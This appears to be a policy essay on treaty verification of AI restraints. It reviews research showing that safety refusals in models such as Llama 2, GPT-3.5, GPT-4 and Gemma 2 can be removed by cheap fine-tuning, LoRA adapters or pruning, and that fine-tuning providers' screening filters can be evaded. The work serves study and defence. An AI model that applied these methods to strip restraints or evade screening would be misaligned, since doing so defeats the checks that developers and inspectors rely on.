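# Removing AI safety training by cheap fine-tuning, and what it means for verifying restraints on a state's AI

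## What an inspection of an AI model would certify

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a chemical weapon. Experiments since 2023 have shown that anyone who can alter a model's internal numbers can undo this training quickly and cheaply, in one well-known case for under 200 dollars of computing. The usual worry is misuse by criminals or terrorists, but the finding also matters for arms control, because under some proposed international agreements on AI, states would promise that their models will refuse to do certain things, and inspectors would then test the models. A state that keeps the tested model on its own computers could retrain it after the inspectors leave.

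*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of such a promise: a state's model will not carry out a military first strike. Suppose, as a more modest example, that a general staff uses a language model to draft operational plans. Under a treaty, the state has trained the model to decline any request to draft an unprovoked attack, but it still drafts defensive plans, supply schedules and exercises. A trained disposition not to do certain things is a restraint, and the other side's inspectors want to know whether the model has this one.

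### Where the restraint is stored

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in a file that its owner can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model and change it.

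Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. One step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nearly all the training discussed in this field repeats some version of that step, with different examples and different definitions of error.

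Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. The network learns to predict text across billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, including warfare, and has little tendency to withhold any of it.

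Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to turn a base model into a usable assistant, and safety training is one use of it: people write sample answers in which the assistant declines, or they rate its answers and the training rewards the ones they prefer. For the planning model, the trainers would pair requests for an unprovoked attack with refusals, and requests for a defensive plan with a plan. The refusals end up in the same weights as the geography, the logistics and the military history. The file contains no separate rulebook that an inspector could read or put under seal. (Commercial products often add filters that block harmful requests or answers, but these are separate programs around the model, and whoever runs the model can leave them out.)

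Engineers measure training effort in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher and Thiergart use 10^25 FLOP as an example of a large training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that fine-tuning normally takes a small fraction of the computing used for pretraining, but it lists an exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much computing as its pretraining.

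### Declining a request and lacking the knowledge

Safety training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge intact. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on artificial tasks, chosen so that they could see what it had changed inside the model. Fine-tuning rarely altered the capabilities the model had learned in pretraining. It typically added a minimal change on top of them, which they called a "wrapper". A few further training steps on a related task restored the capability that the wrapper had hidden.

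Artificial tasks are very different from military planning, and fine-tuning does not always act as just a wrapper over what a model can already do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, cites work in which fine-tuning added new capabilities. But it also reports that pretrained models are resistant to forgetting, which matters more to an inspector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports the argument that safety training often acts as a suppressive wrapper over existing capabilities.

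That review also describes a different approach, in which developers shape what the model learns during pretraining. Models with 6.9 billion weights built this way resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on biological-threat material. It is hard to see how this would help with the planning model, because planning a counter-attack requires most of the knowledge needed to plan an attack, and the general staff wants the model for that knowledge. So the restraint has to lie in the model's disposition, the part that fine-tuning changes most easily.

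A model that refuses because it lacks knowledge can look, from the outside, like one that refuses for safety reasons. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four questions. Each set had one question that a model should decline because it cannot know the answer, one that it should decline on grounds of safety or policy, and an answerable counterpart to each. In all six of the fairly small models they examined, the shift in internal signals from answering to refusing pointed in much the same direction for both kinds, with similarity peaking at between 0.70 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. Signals specific to one kind or the other emerged mainly in the later layers. An inspector who reads only the answers sees none of these signals. The difference between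 the two kinds of refusal matters because a model that cannot plan an attack would have to be taught how, whereas one that can but refuses would only need its refusals trained away.

### What the inspectors can write down

The inspectors give the planning model a set of test requests and record its refusal rate, which is the share it declines of the requests it was trained to decline. If it declines 990 of 1,000 such requests, the rate is 99%. The inspectors then certify that a particular model file passed particular tests on a particular day, and each of those three details limits what the certificate is worth.

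In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often 31 general-purpose models refuse military questions. They work at EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for military use, and they count refusals as faults, so they test with questions they think a soldier should be able to ask. An inspector would want the model to refuse, but could measure refusals in much the same way. Their software searches replies for typical phrases of refusal. When it finds one, a second model classifies the reply as a refusal on grounds of safety or policy, an evasion, or a lack of information. Blank replies are counted separately because they probably come from outside filters, which are much easier to remove than the model's own behaviour.

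A refusal rate means very little without the list of questions used to measure it. DeepSeek R1, a downloadable Chinese model from January 2025, refused 25.8% of 221 questions written by US Army veterans, but only 8.9% of 1,500 machine-written variations of the same questions. The ranking of models also depends on the test set. Command R+ refused 80.8% of the veterans' questions, against 41.6% for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, but on a third set, generated by a model from a list of military topics, Command R+ refused 27.6% and Grok 84.3%. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test set, which also treats refusal as a failure, recorded a refusal rate of only 1.3% for DeepSeek R1.

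Even if the planning model declines all 1,000 requests, it could still comply with up to about 3 in every 1,000 requests drawn from the same pool, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests drawn at random, and an officer who wants an attack plan will keep rephrasing his request until something works. Scher and Thiergart regard testing as the natural way to check a promise about behaviour, but they advise against relying on current testing techniques, partly because tests do not establish what a model is inclined to do in general and partly because the developer may well corrupt them. They estimate that it would take "1–100? years" to make such promises verifiable.

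Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for testing another state's model: the inspectors must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the tests must measure what they claim to measure. The first condition is hard to meet because copies are easy to make and a modified copy can carry the same name. Even with no treaty at stake, developers often modify a model after outside testers see it and before customers get it. Testing the models a state offers to the public would not solve this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that such checks would not reveal large deployments that are not public, and a general staff's planning model is unlikely to be public.

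### Who can change the model

The importance of the certificate's date depends on who can alter the weights afterwards. People who can only send requests to a model running on a company's computers may find a wording that gets past the restraint, but this doesn't change the weights, and the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

Some companies let customers submit their own examples and then run the fine-tuning for them, so the customer obtains an altered model without receiving its weights. This can also remove the model's restraints, but the provider can screen the examples, test the altered model and withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which surveys experiments in removing restraints, judges removal to be far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

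The state in the running example is a holder, meaning that it has the model's weights and the computers to run and retrain it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the original developer of a downloadable model can neither restrict access to it nor control its inputs and outputs. Likewise, no outside party can do either when a government has the weights in its own data centre.

A state may be only a customer of an AI company, which can refuse to permit some uses of its products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that in October 2026 the US Department of Defense confirmed it had stopped using the products of the AI company Anthropic, after a long dispute over the company's objections to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A state that holds the model itself does not need a supplier's permission.

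This is why experiments on downloadable models bear most directly on treaty verification. A researcher who has downloaded a model is in the holder's position, with the file, some chips and no provider watching. A state that built its own model is probably better placed than the researcher, because it also has the training data and code, which developers who release weights usually keep back, and it has more money and chips. What a university group can do to a downloaded model is therefore a conservative estimate of what a state could do to a comparable one. A state's best model might be larger and its restraint better made, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even techniques meant to make downloadable models resist such changes, according to an update on technical safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). No defence yet stops a determined attacker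 who has the weights, according to the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in March 2026.

### How a certificate goes out of date

The closest study of how test results age comes from a civilian field. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025, and a third was no longer available by the route used for the tests. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Facchini concludes that an audit result is a claim about a model as of a given date, and uses "temporal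 validity" for the period in which the result still accurately describes the model offered under that name.

In Facchini's account, much depends on who controls changes to the model. The study leaves out organisations that hold the weights themselves, because they decide when their system changes and so are mostly safe from surprises. Between rival states, the general staff will not be surprised by a change to its own planning model, but the inspectors who rely on the certificate might be.

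The change need not be a deliberate breach. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists events that should reopen the conclusions of an evaluation, including a model update, a revised prompt and a new type of request. A working headquarters would routinely produce all three. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can accidentally remove a safety wrapper. This does not always happen. FitzGerald and colleagues found that a military version of gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. But they regarded those refusals as a defect to fix, and a general staff whose planning model kept declining legitimate work would probably agree.

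So the certificate is good evidence about the model in use for only a limited time after the inspection. That might be years for a sealed machine that nobody could alter. But if the model's holder can retrain it in an afternoon and has a reason to, the certificate could be out of date within a day, unless something prevents the retraining or reveals it.

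## Llama 2-Chat: safety training undone for under 200 dollars

The claim that a state could retrain its model in an afternoon goes back to experiments from 2023. That year Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. The chat versions, Llama 2-Chat, come in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights (7B, 13B and 70B), and Meta had trained them extensively to refuse harmful requests. The 13B model, for instance, went through five rounds of training on about 100,000 safety examples. Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes this work in detail but does not discuss whether someone with the weights could train the refusals away.

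### One rented chip

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training in all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, as they report in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned the models on harmful requests paired with answers that complied, using a single GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run. Renting the GPU and generating the examples cost less than 200 dollars, not counting the researchers' time. The same approach worked on Mixtral, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI.

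The team measured refusals with two tests. AdvBench, written by other researchers, contains 520 harmful instructions. The original models refused almost all of them, and the altered 70B model refused five, or about 1%. The team thought AdvBench had significant limitations, so they also built their own test, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. The original 70B model refused 744 of these (95%) and the altered one refused five (0.6%). They then added 103 questions on copyright, which the fine-tuning examples had not covered. With those included, the altered model's refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright, so the model had mostly stopped refusing on that subject too.

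The team counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. On RefusalBench, a person also read all 886 answers from the altered model and added any refusals the search had missed. A damaged model that produces nonsense would also score as not refusing, so the team ran two standard tests of general ability to rule this out. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the 70B model scored 0.62 before the retraining and 0.63 after. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most likely continuation of a passage, its score went from 0.82 to 0.83.

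These scores show that the retraining did no general damage, but not that the answers to harmful requests were any good, because neither test includes requests the original model would have refused. An altered planning model might likewise comply with every request for an attack plan but write bad plans. The general staff would still have a fair idea of the attack plans' quality from the model's defensive plans, which it had already been using.

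When the team added a simple wording trick to the AdvBench requests, the original models refused only 35–55% of them, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none. Someone using the trick could therefore get about half of these requests past the original models without changing any weights. Thorough testing could find such a trick before anyone signs the certificate, but it could not find retraining done afterwards.

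Lermen and his colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training examples and the exact method, so nobody else can repeat their experiment exactly. The main reason to trust the result is that other groups got similar results with different methods.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

The experiment was cheap mainly because of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large models. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, called matrices. A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a matrix *W*, and passes on the result, *h* = *Wx*. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

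*h* = *Wx* + *BAx* = (*W* + *BA*)*x*

Training changes only *B* and *A*, which together form the adapter.

Suppose *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, and so 64 million weights. For an adapter of rank 8, *B* has 8,000 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 8,000 columns. Each contains 64,000 numbers, so training sets 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 1/500 as many. The product *BA* is again 8,000 by 8,000, so the adapter can change every weight in the layer, but not independently. *A* reduces the input to eight numbers, and *B* turns them into a correction to the output that combines at most eight directions.

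Because *W* stays fixed during training, the computer can store it at lower precision. Lermen and colleagues report that the 70B model then needs roughly 70–80 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one high-end GPU.

An adapter is also a small, separate file. People share adapters and can attach them to a model or detach them, like browser plug-ins. This makes inspection harder, because the certified file can stay unchanged on the disk while the computer runs it with an adapter. To know which model is in use, inspectors have to check what the computer is running as well as what it has stored.

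Lermen and his colleagues suggest that developers might one day guarantee that a model withstands LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank. That would be useful against people with one rented chip, but a state with its own data centre could use a higher rank or retrain all the weights.

### A hundred examples

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained all the weights and tested how few examples were enough to undo safety training. They fine-tuned eight safety-trained models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, on 100 harmful questions with answers. The models came from five organisations, including Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The fine-tuning took no more than one hour of GPU time. They then asked 200 new questions from three categories, including illegal activity and hate speech, that were absent from the fine-tuning examples. The original models gave violating answers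 to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions, and the fine-tuned models to between 98% and 99.5%.

For the 13B version of Llama 2-Chat, 50 examples raised the rate from zero to 93%, 100 examples to 99.5%, and 500 to 100%. Meta had used about a thousand times as many examples to train the model to refuse as Yang and his colleagues used to remove the refusals.

Human graders also rated the answers, putting 76% in the most harmful of five classes and another 18% in the next. These ratings suggest that the altered model was writing something of substance, which a refusal rate alone can't show. But the graders were judging harm, and an answer can look very harmful and still be wrong.

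The models again largely kept their general abilities. Across the eight models, the change in average score over six tests ranged from −1.0 to +2.6 points out of 100. Scores on single tests changed more, in both directions. For example, one of the Chinese Baichuan models lost 6.3 points on practical common sense and gained 7.9 on reasoning. A user who depended on one particular skill would therefore want to check it.

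The loss of restraint also extended well beyond the training examples. All 100 were in English, but the altered 13B Llama model gave violating answers to 98.5% of questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model had done so for about 19% of questions in each of these languages and none in English, so an inspector should test a model in every language its users speak. Each example contained only one question, but the altered model was still complying at the second turn in 28 of 30 conversations.

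This spread is a problem for a certificate that covers one narrow restraint. A general staff might retrain its planning model just to stop it declining legitimate work, using no examples about unprovoked attacks, and the treaty restraint could disappear along with the other refusals. Neither of the 2023 experiments tested a restraint of this kind. Refusing only unprovoked attacks requires a subtler distinction than refusing questions about malware, but the subtler refusal is not necessarily harder to remove.

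### Why so little training is enough

Fine-tuning can remove safety training quickly partly because safety training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so the model doesn't have to learn anything new. But fine-tuning still has to undo a habit that took 100,000 examples to instil, and two studies from 2024 help explain why that takes so little time.

The first concerns the opening words of an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. When they put 330 harmful requests to the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers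 to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with a refusal, that share fell to as little as 2.1%. The base model had already learned from its training text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57%.

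The arithmetic of probabilities makes clear how a model can be safe at the start of an answer and nowhere else. Write *x* for the request, *h* for a harmful answer and *h*₁ for its first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁)

If safety training pushes the first factor to nearly zero, the product is also nearly zero, and the model passes its tests. The second factor can stay as high as it was in the base model, because little in the training pushes it down. The sample refusals that people write refuse from the start, so they don't show the model how to break off halfway through a harmful answer. And when training rewards good answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation that could lower its reward.

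Fine-tuning then needs to restore only the first factor, and an ordinary training step acts mostly on that factor. The error on a token is −log of the probability that the model gave it, so a token that safety training has made very improbable produces a large error and a large correction. When Qi and his colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 harmful examples, the corrections were by far the largest at the first few tokens. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

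A further experiment makes it likely that the large corrections at the start cause the loss of restraint rather than merely accompany it. The researchers altered the fine-tuning so that it penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens only lightly. After fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, the 7B model gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since the company chooses the method. But a holder also chooses its own method, and has no reason to pick one that protects the restraint.

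Qi and his colleagues also measured the accidental loss of restraint that Jain and colleagues had warned of. After they fine-tuned the Llama model on a harmless task, summarising conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. The rate for Gemma, a Google model of similar size, rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Changes to safety training can make the restraint reach deeper into an answer. Qi and his colleagues gave the 7B model extra training on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. When supplied with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model carried on in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the original model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a deeper effect from changing the order of the safety training: averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th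 and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. Models also seem to detect harmful content that they go on producing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of this recognition grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, but show up clearly only when researchers insert special markers, such as the one that normally opens the model's turn.

So shallow restraint is a result of how developers have trained their models so far, and they can improve on it. Deeper restraint would make a certificate more accurate on the day of the inspection, because the model would be harder to persuade to misbehave, but it would do less to keep the certificate accurate afterwards. Qi and colleagues' model with deeper restraint held up better when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break it, though in several cases this did less damage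 than before.

### A small part of the weights

The second study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), estimated how much each weight in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat contributes to refusing harmful requests and to ordinary tasks. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. Setting these weights to zero raised the 7B model's compliance with 100 harmful instructions from 0% to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original.

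The authors describe the loss of ability as mild. That is a little generous for the worst cases, because blind guessing would score near 0.38 on this mix of two-option and four-option questions. They got a cleaner result by removing simple patterns that run through a whole matrix instead of single weights. A matrix in this model is the sum of 4,096 such patterns, and removing fewer than 100 was enough to weaken the model's restraints. In one case the model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and its accuracy was still 0.58. This kind of change has the same mathematical form as a low-rank adapter, which helps explain why adapters remove restraints so well.

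Protecting the 3%, as a developer or a treaty might try to do, appears to give only limited resistance to fine-tuning. Wei and his colleagues tested this by holding the most safety-relevant weights fixed during fine-tuning. With ten fine-tuning examples, fixing 67% of the weights reduced compliance from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, it reduced compliance only from 94% to 89%. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

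Removing the 3% of weights described as "safety weights" is one way to remove the restraint, but fine-tuning can evidently remove it without changing them. An inspector who checked only that these weights were unchanged would learn very little about how the model behaves. The inspector would have to establish that every weight was the same.

The study covers only one family of models because few others with thorough safety training were available to download at the time. Wei and his colleagues also found that zeroing the weights most important for refusals, without first excluding those needed for ordinary work, cut accuracy to about 0.35, no better than guessing. They suggest that developers might build safer models by making the two sets of weights hard to separate. That would at least obstruct anyone trying to remove the restraint by zeroing weights, but fine-tuning could still work around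 it.

### Six methods compared in 2026

Llama 2 is now an old model, and the 2023 experiments each used only one retraining method. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on four later models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers tested each model with 1,900 unsafe questions and used a majority vote of three other models to classify answers as safe or unsafe. The vote matched human judgement on 84% of a sample of 200 answers. The table shows the share of questions that got an unsafe answer. The last column shows an additional comparison in which the researchers retrained every weight.

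| Model | Original | After LoRA | After the most effective of the six methods | After retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 35% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 53% | 78% | 78% | 79% |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 25% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2% | 9% | 80% | 51% |

The old result still holds for the first three models, and now takes less data. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 13 examples, one for each category of harmful request, was enough to compromise them. The models had quite different strengths and weaknesses beforehand, but after retraining they gave unsafe answers in much the same categories, which the choice of fine-tuning examples seems to have determined. Inspectors who measure how firm a restraint is may therefore learn little about how much of it would survive retraining.

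Gemma 2 was the safest of the four models to begin with, and five of the six methods had little effect on it, the best of them reaching 23%. The sixth reached 80%, while training less than 1% as many numbers as full retraining, which reached only 51%. Zhang and his colleagues could not explain why Gemma 2 was more resistant, because the companies do not publish their safety data. A claim that a restraint resists tampering is only as reliable as the range of methods used to test it. Inspectors who tested Gemma 2 with LoRA, or even full retraining, would have greatly overestimated how well its restraint would last.

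The models also kept most of their general abilities here. Their average score on four tests fell from 74.7 to 73.6 with the method that overcame Gemma 2's safety training, and to 68.5 with LoRA. Much of the larger drop came from Llama 3.1, which began failing to follow instructions on how to format its answers.

The study leaves out models that companies keep private and the more expensive kind of safety training that relies on continuing human feedback.

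Zhang and his colleagues also tried to restore the restraints on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, as a treaty body might demand after discovering a breach, but they only partly succeeded. The method that generally restored the most safety also reduced the models' abilities the most, and it worked less well on models altered with LoRA. In one series of trials with Llama 3.1, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. Where the attempt to remove Gemma 2's restraints had failed, some of the repair methods even made the model less safe.

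They then alternated removal and repair on Llama 3.1 for five rounds. General ability declined modestly, and with two of the three sets of repair examples, both removals and repairs gradually became less effective. Repair did not restore the original model even when it used the same examples as removal, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. If inspectors found that a state had retrained its planning model, they would do better to insist that it delete the altered version and reload the certified file than to accept a promise to train the restraint back in.

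## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: restraints lost through a provider's fine-tuning service

The Llama 2 experiments used downloaded weights. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, on its own computers, so nobody outside the company could alter them directly. That year it began offering fine-tuning as a service, in which customers supply the examples but never receive the weights. At the time, the only setting customers could choose was how many times the training ran through the examples.

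A state that rents a model from a foreign company is in much the same position as a customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In late 2023, two research groups showed that a customer could use the service to remove most of a model's restraints. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now obsolete and OpenAI is winding the service down, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. But one of the groups also measured how much restraint was lost by accident when a model was fine-tuned on harmless material. This may matter more to an inspector than deliberate removal, because a state that fails a re-test could plausibly say the loss was accidental.

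### Ten examples for 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The run with 10 examples cost less than 20 cents. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 330 new harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

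Ten examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, and 100 raised it to 91.8%. The team repeated the experiment on the 7B version of Llama 2-Chat, which they ran themselves. Its rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and five training steps, and to about 80% with 50 or 100 examples. So keeping the weights secret did not make GPT-3.5 any harder to alter than a model anyone could download.

The researchers left for later study how realistic and how large the harm might be. They report that the altered models could still do ordinary tasks well.

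OpenAI was already screening customers' fine-tuning examples in 2023, but as far as the team knew, the screening flagged none of theirs. To find out why, the team ran the 100 harmful examples through other filters. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, using the same grading instructions as in the main test, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score, so OpenAI could have caught them with a model it already had.

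### GPT-4

OpenAI gave another group, Zhan, Fang and colleagues, early access to fine-tuning for GPT-4, then its most capable model, to look for weaknesses. For *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), they trained the model on 340 examples and tested it with 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 complied with four of them, including borderline ones such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned model complied with 56, or 94.9%.

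The 59 requests came from the same pool as the training examples, so the result probably overstates the effect of the fine-tuning. The group also wrote 16 harder requests, and the altered model complied with ten straight away. It complied with the other six only after manipulation over several turns, which did not work on the original GPT-4. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened the restraint well beyond the training examples, though more for some requests than for others.

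GPT-4 lost little of its ability. Its score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, fell from 0.820 to 0.813, and its largest drop on any of the five tests was three points out of 100, in common-sense reasoning.

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under 245 dollars. That total includes people's time to write requests and check answers, whereas the 20 cents covers only the fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning accounts for an estimated 63 dollars or so of the total. The figure is an estimate because OpenAI had not yet published a price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

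Both groups told OpenAI what they had found. When Zhan and his colleagues published their paper in November 2023, OpenAI's filter was rejecting some harmful requests but still let their own examples through. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) reports that the filter blocked its openly harmful training sets for GPT-4. Harmless sets passed, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-4's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

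### What a provider can do

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three safeguards as current practice: screening the training examples, testing the finished model and monitoring its use. Microsoft, which also sells fine-tuning, rejects a job if it finds too much harmful content in the examples, and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for customers, the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. For GPT-5 and later models, it also sorts incoming requests by risk. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests gets a warning, and if it carries on, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also block individual users.

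A provider can also intervene in the training by mixing examples of refusals into every job. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples alone raised the model's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. With 100 refusals mixed in, the rate was 23.0%, which is much lower but still far above the original.

These safeguards have two drawbacks for arms control. First, a provider designs them around its own policies. The blocks on individual users that OpenAI describes currently concern suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A request to draft an unprovoked attack might not trigger any of the safeguards unless a treaty obliged the provider to look for it. Second, screening requires the provider to inspect the customer's data, which the researchers note raises privacy and intellectual property problems. A general staff would have to let a foreign company read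 the plans and exercises it used as training examples.

The safeguards are also unreliable against a customer who sets out to evade them, since researchers have defeated both the screening of training examples and the testing of finished models. A clean record with a provider is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that a customer has not removed a restraint.

In January 2024, several of the researchers behind the GPT-3.5 study wrote a policy brief about it, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that getting around the restraints was just as easy and affordable for models that companies keep to themselves as for downloadable ones, and advised policymakers to put less weight on the distinction. That was a fair reading of the evidence on how hard it is to remove a restraint, but the two cases differ a great deal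 afterwards, because a provider that discovers an altered model can withdraw it and improve its filter for the next customer, whereas Meta can't recall a copy of Llama 2. Henderson and colleagues did allow that models kept by a provider might be easier to safeguard in future.

A provider can also stop offering fine-tuning altogether. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can start no new jobs after 6 January 2027. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The page gives no reason for closing the service, so the closure is not evidence that the safeguards failed. But soon no one will be able to remove restraints through this service as the two groups did in 2023, whereas anyone who keeps a copy of Llama 2 will still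 be able to repeat the experiments on that model.

### Losing a restraint by accident

Qi and his colleagues also fine-tuned both models on ordinary material. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and for Llama they also used LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They went through each collection once. The table shows the harmfulness rates on the same 330 requests. The rates before fine-tuning vary slightly because each collection has its own standing instructions to the model.

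| Model | Harmless training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The models lost much less restraint than they did with harmful examples, but the loss is still serious. If the planning model's refusals fell by as much as GPT-3.5's did with Alpaca, an officer who asked for an attack plan would get one about three times in ten, even if the staff had only wanted to teach the model about a new type of aircraft.

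In both models, the restraints on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning also seemed to weaken more than the others. The researchers suspected that the original safety training had covered some subjects better than others, but they could not rule out pretraining as the cause. Either way, a general safety test may be weak evidence about any particular restraint. After an update, the planning model might still refuse to write malware but agree to plan an attack, or the other way round.

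Qi and his colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns other things, or training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. A later experiment gives some support to the first. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, paired with answers the model had written itself. This did far less damage to its safety than training on the datasets' original answers. After one pass through its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, though after more passes it was slightly less safe. The damage therefore seems to come mostly from material whose content or style is new to the model, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

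That is a problem for a general staff, which would update a model in order to add new material. Mixing refusals into the training data would help, but only partly. When Qi and his colleagues added 500 refusals to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate was 19.7%, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% for the original model. Adding 1,000 did not lower the rate further.

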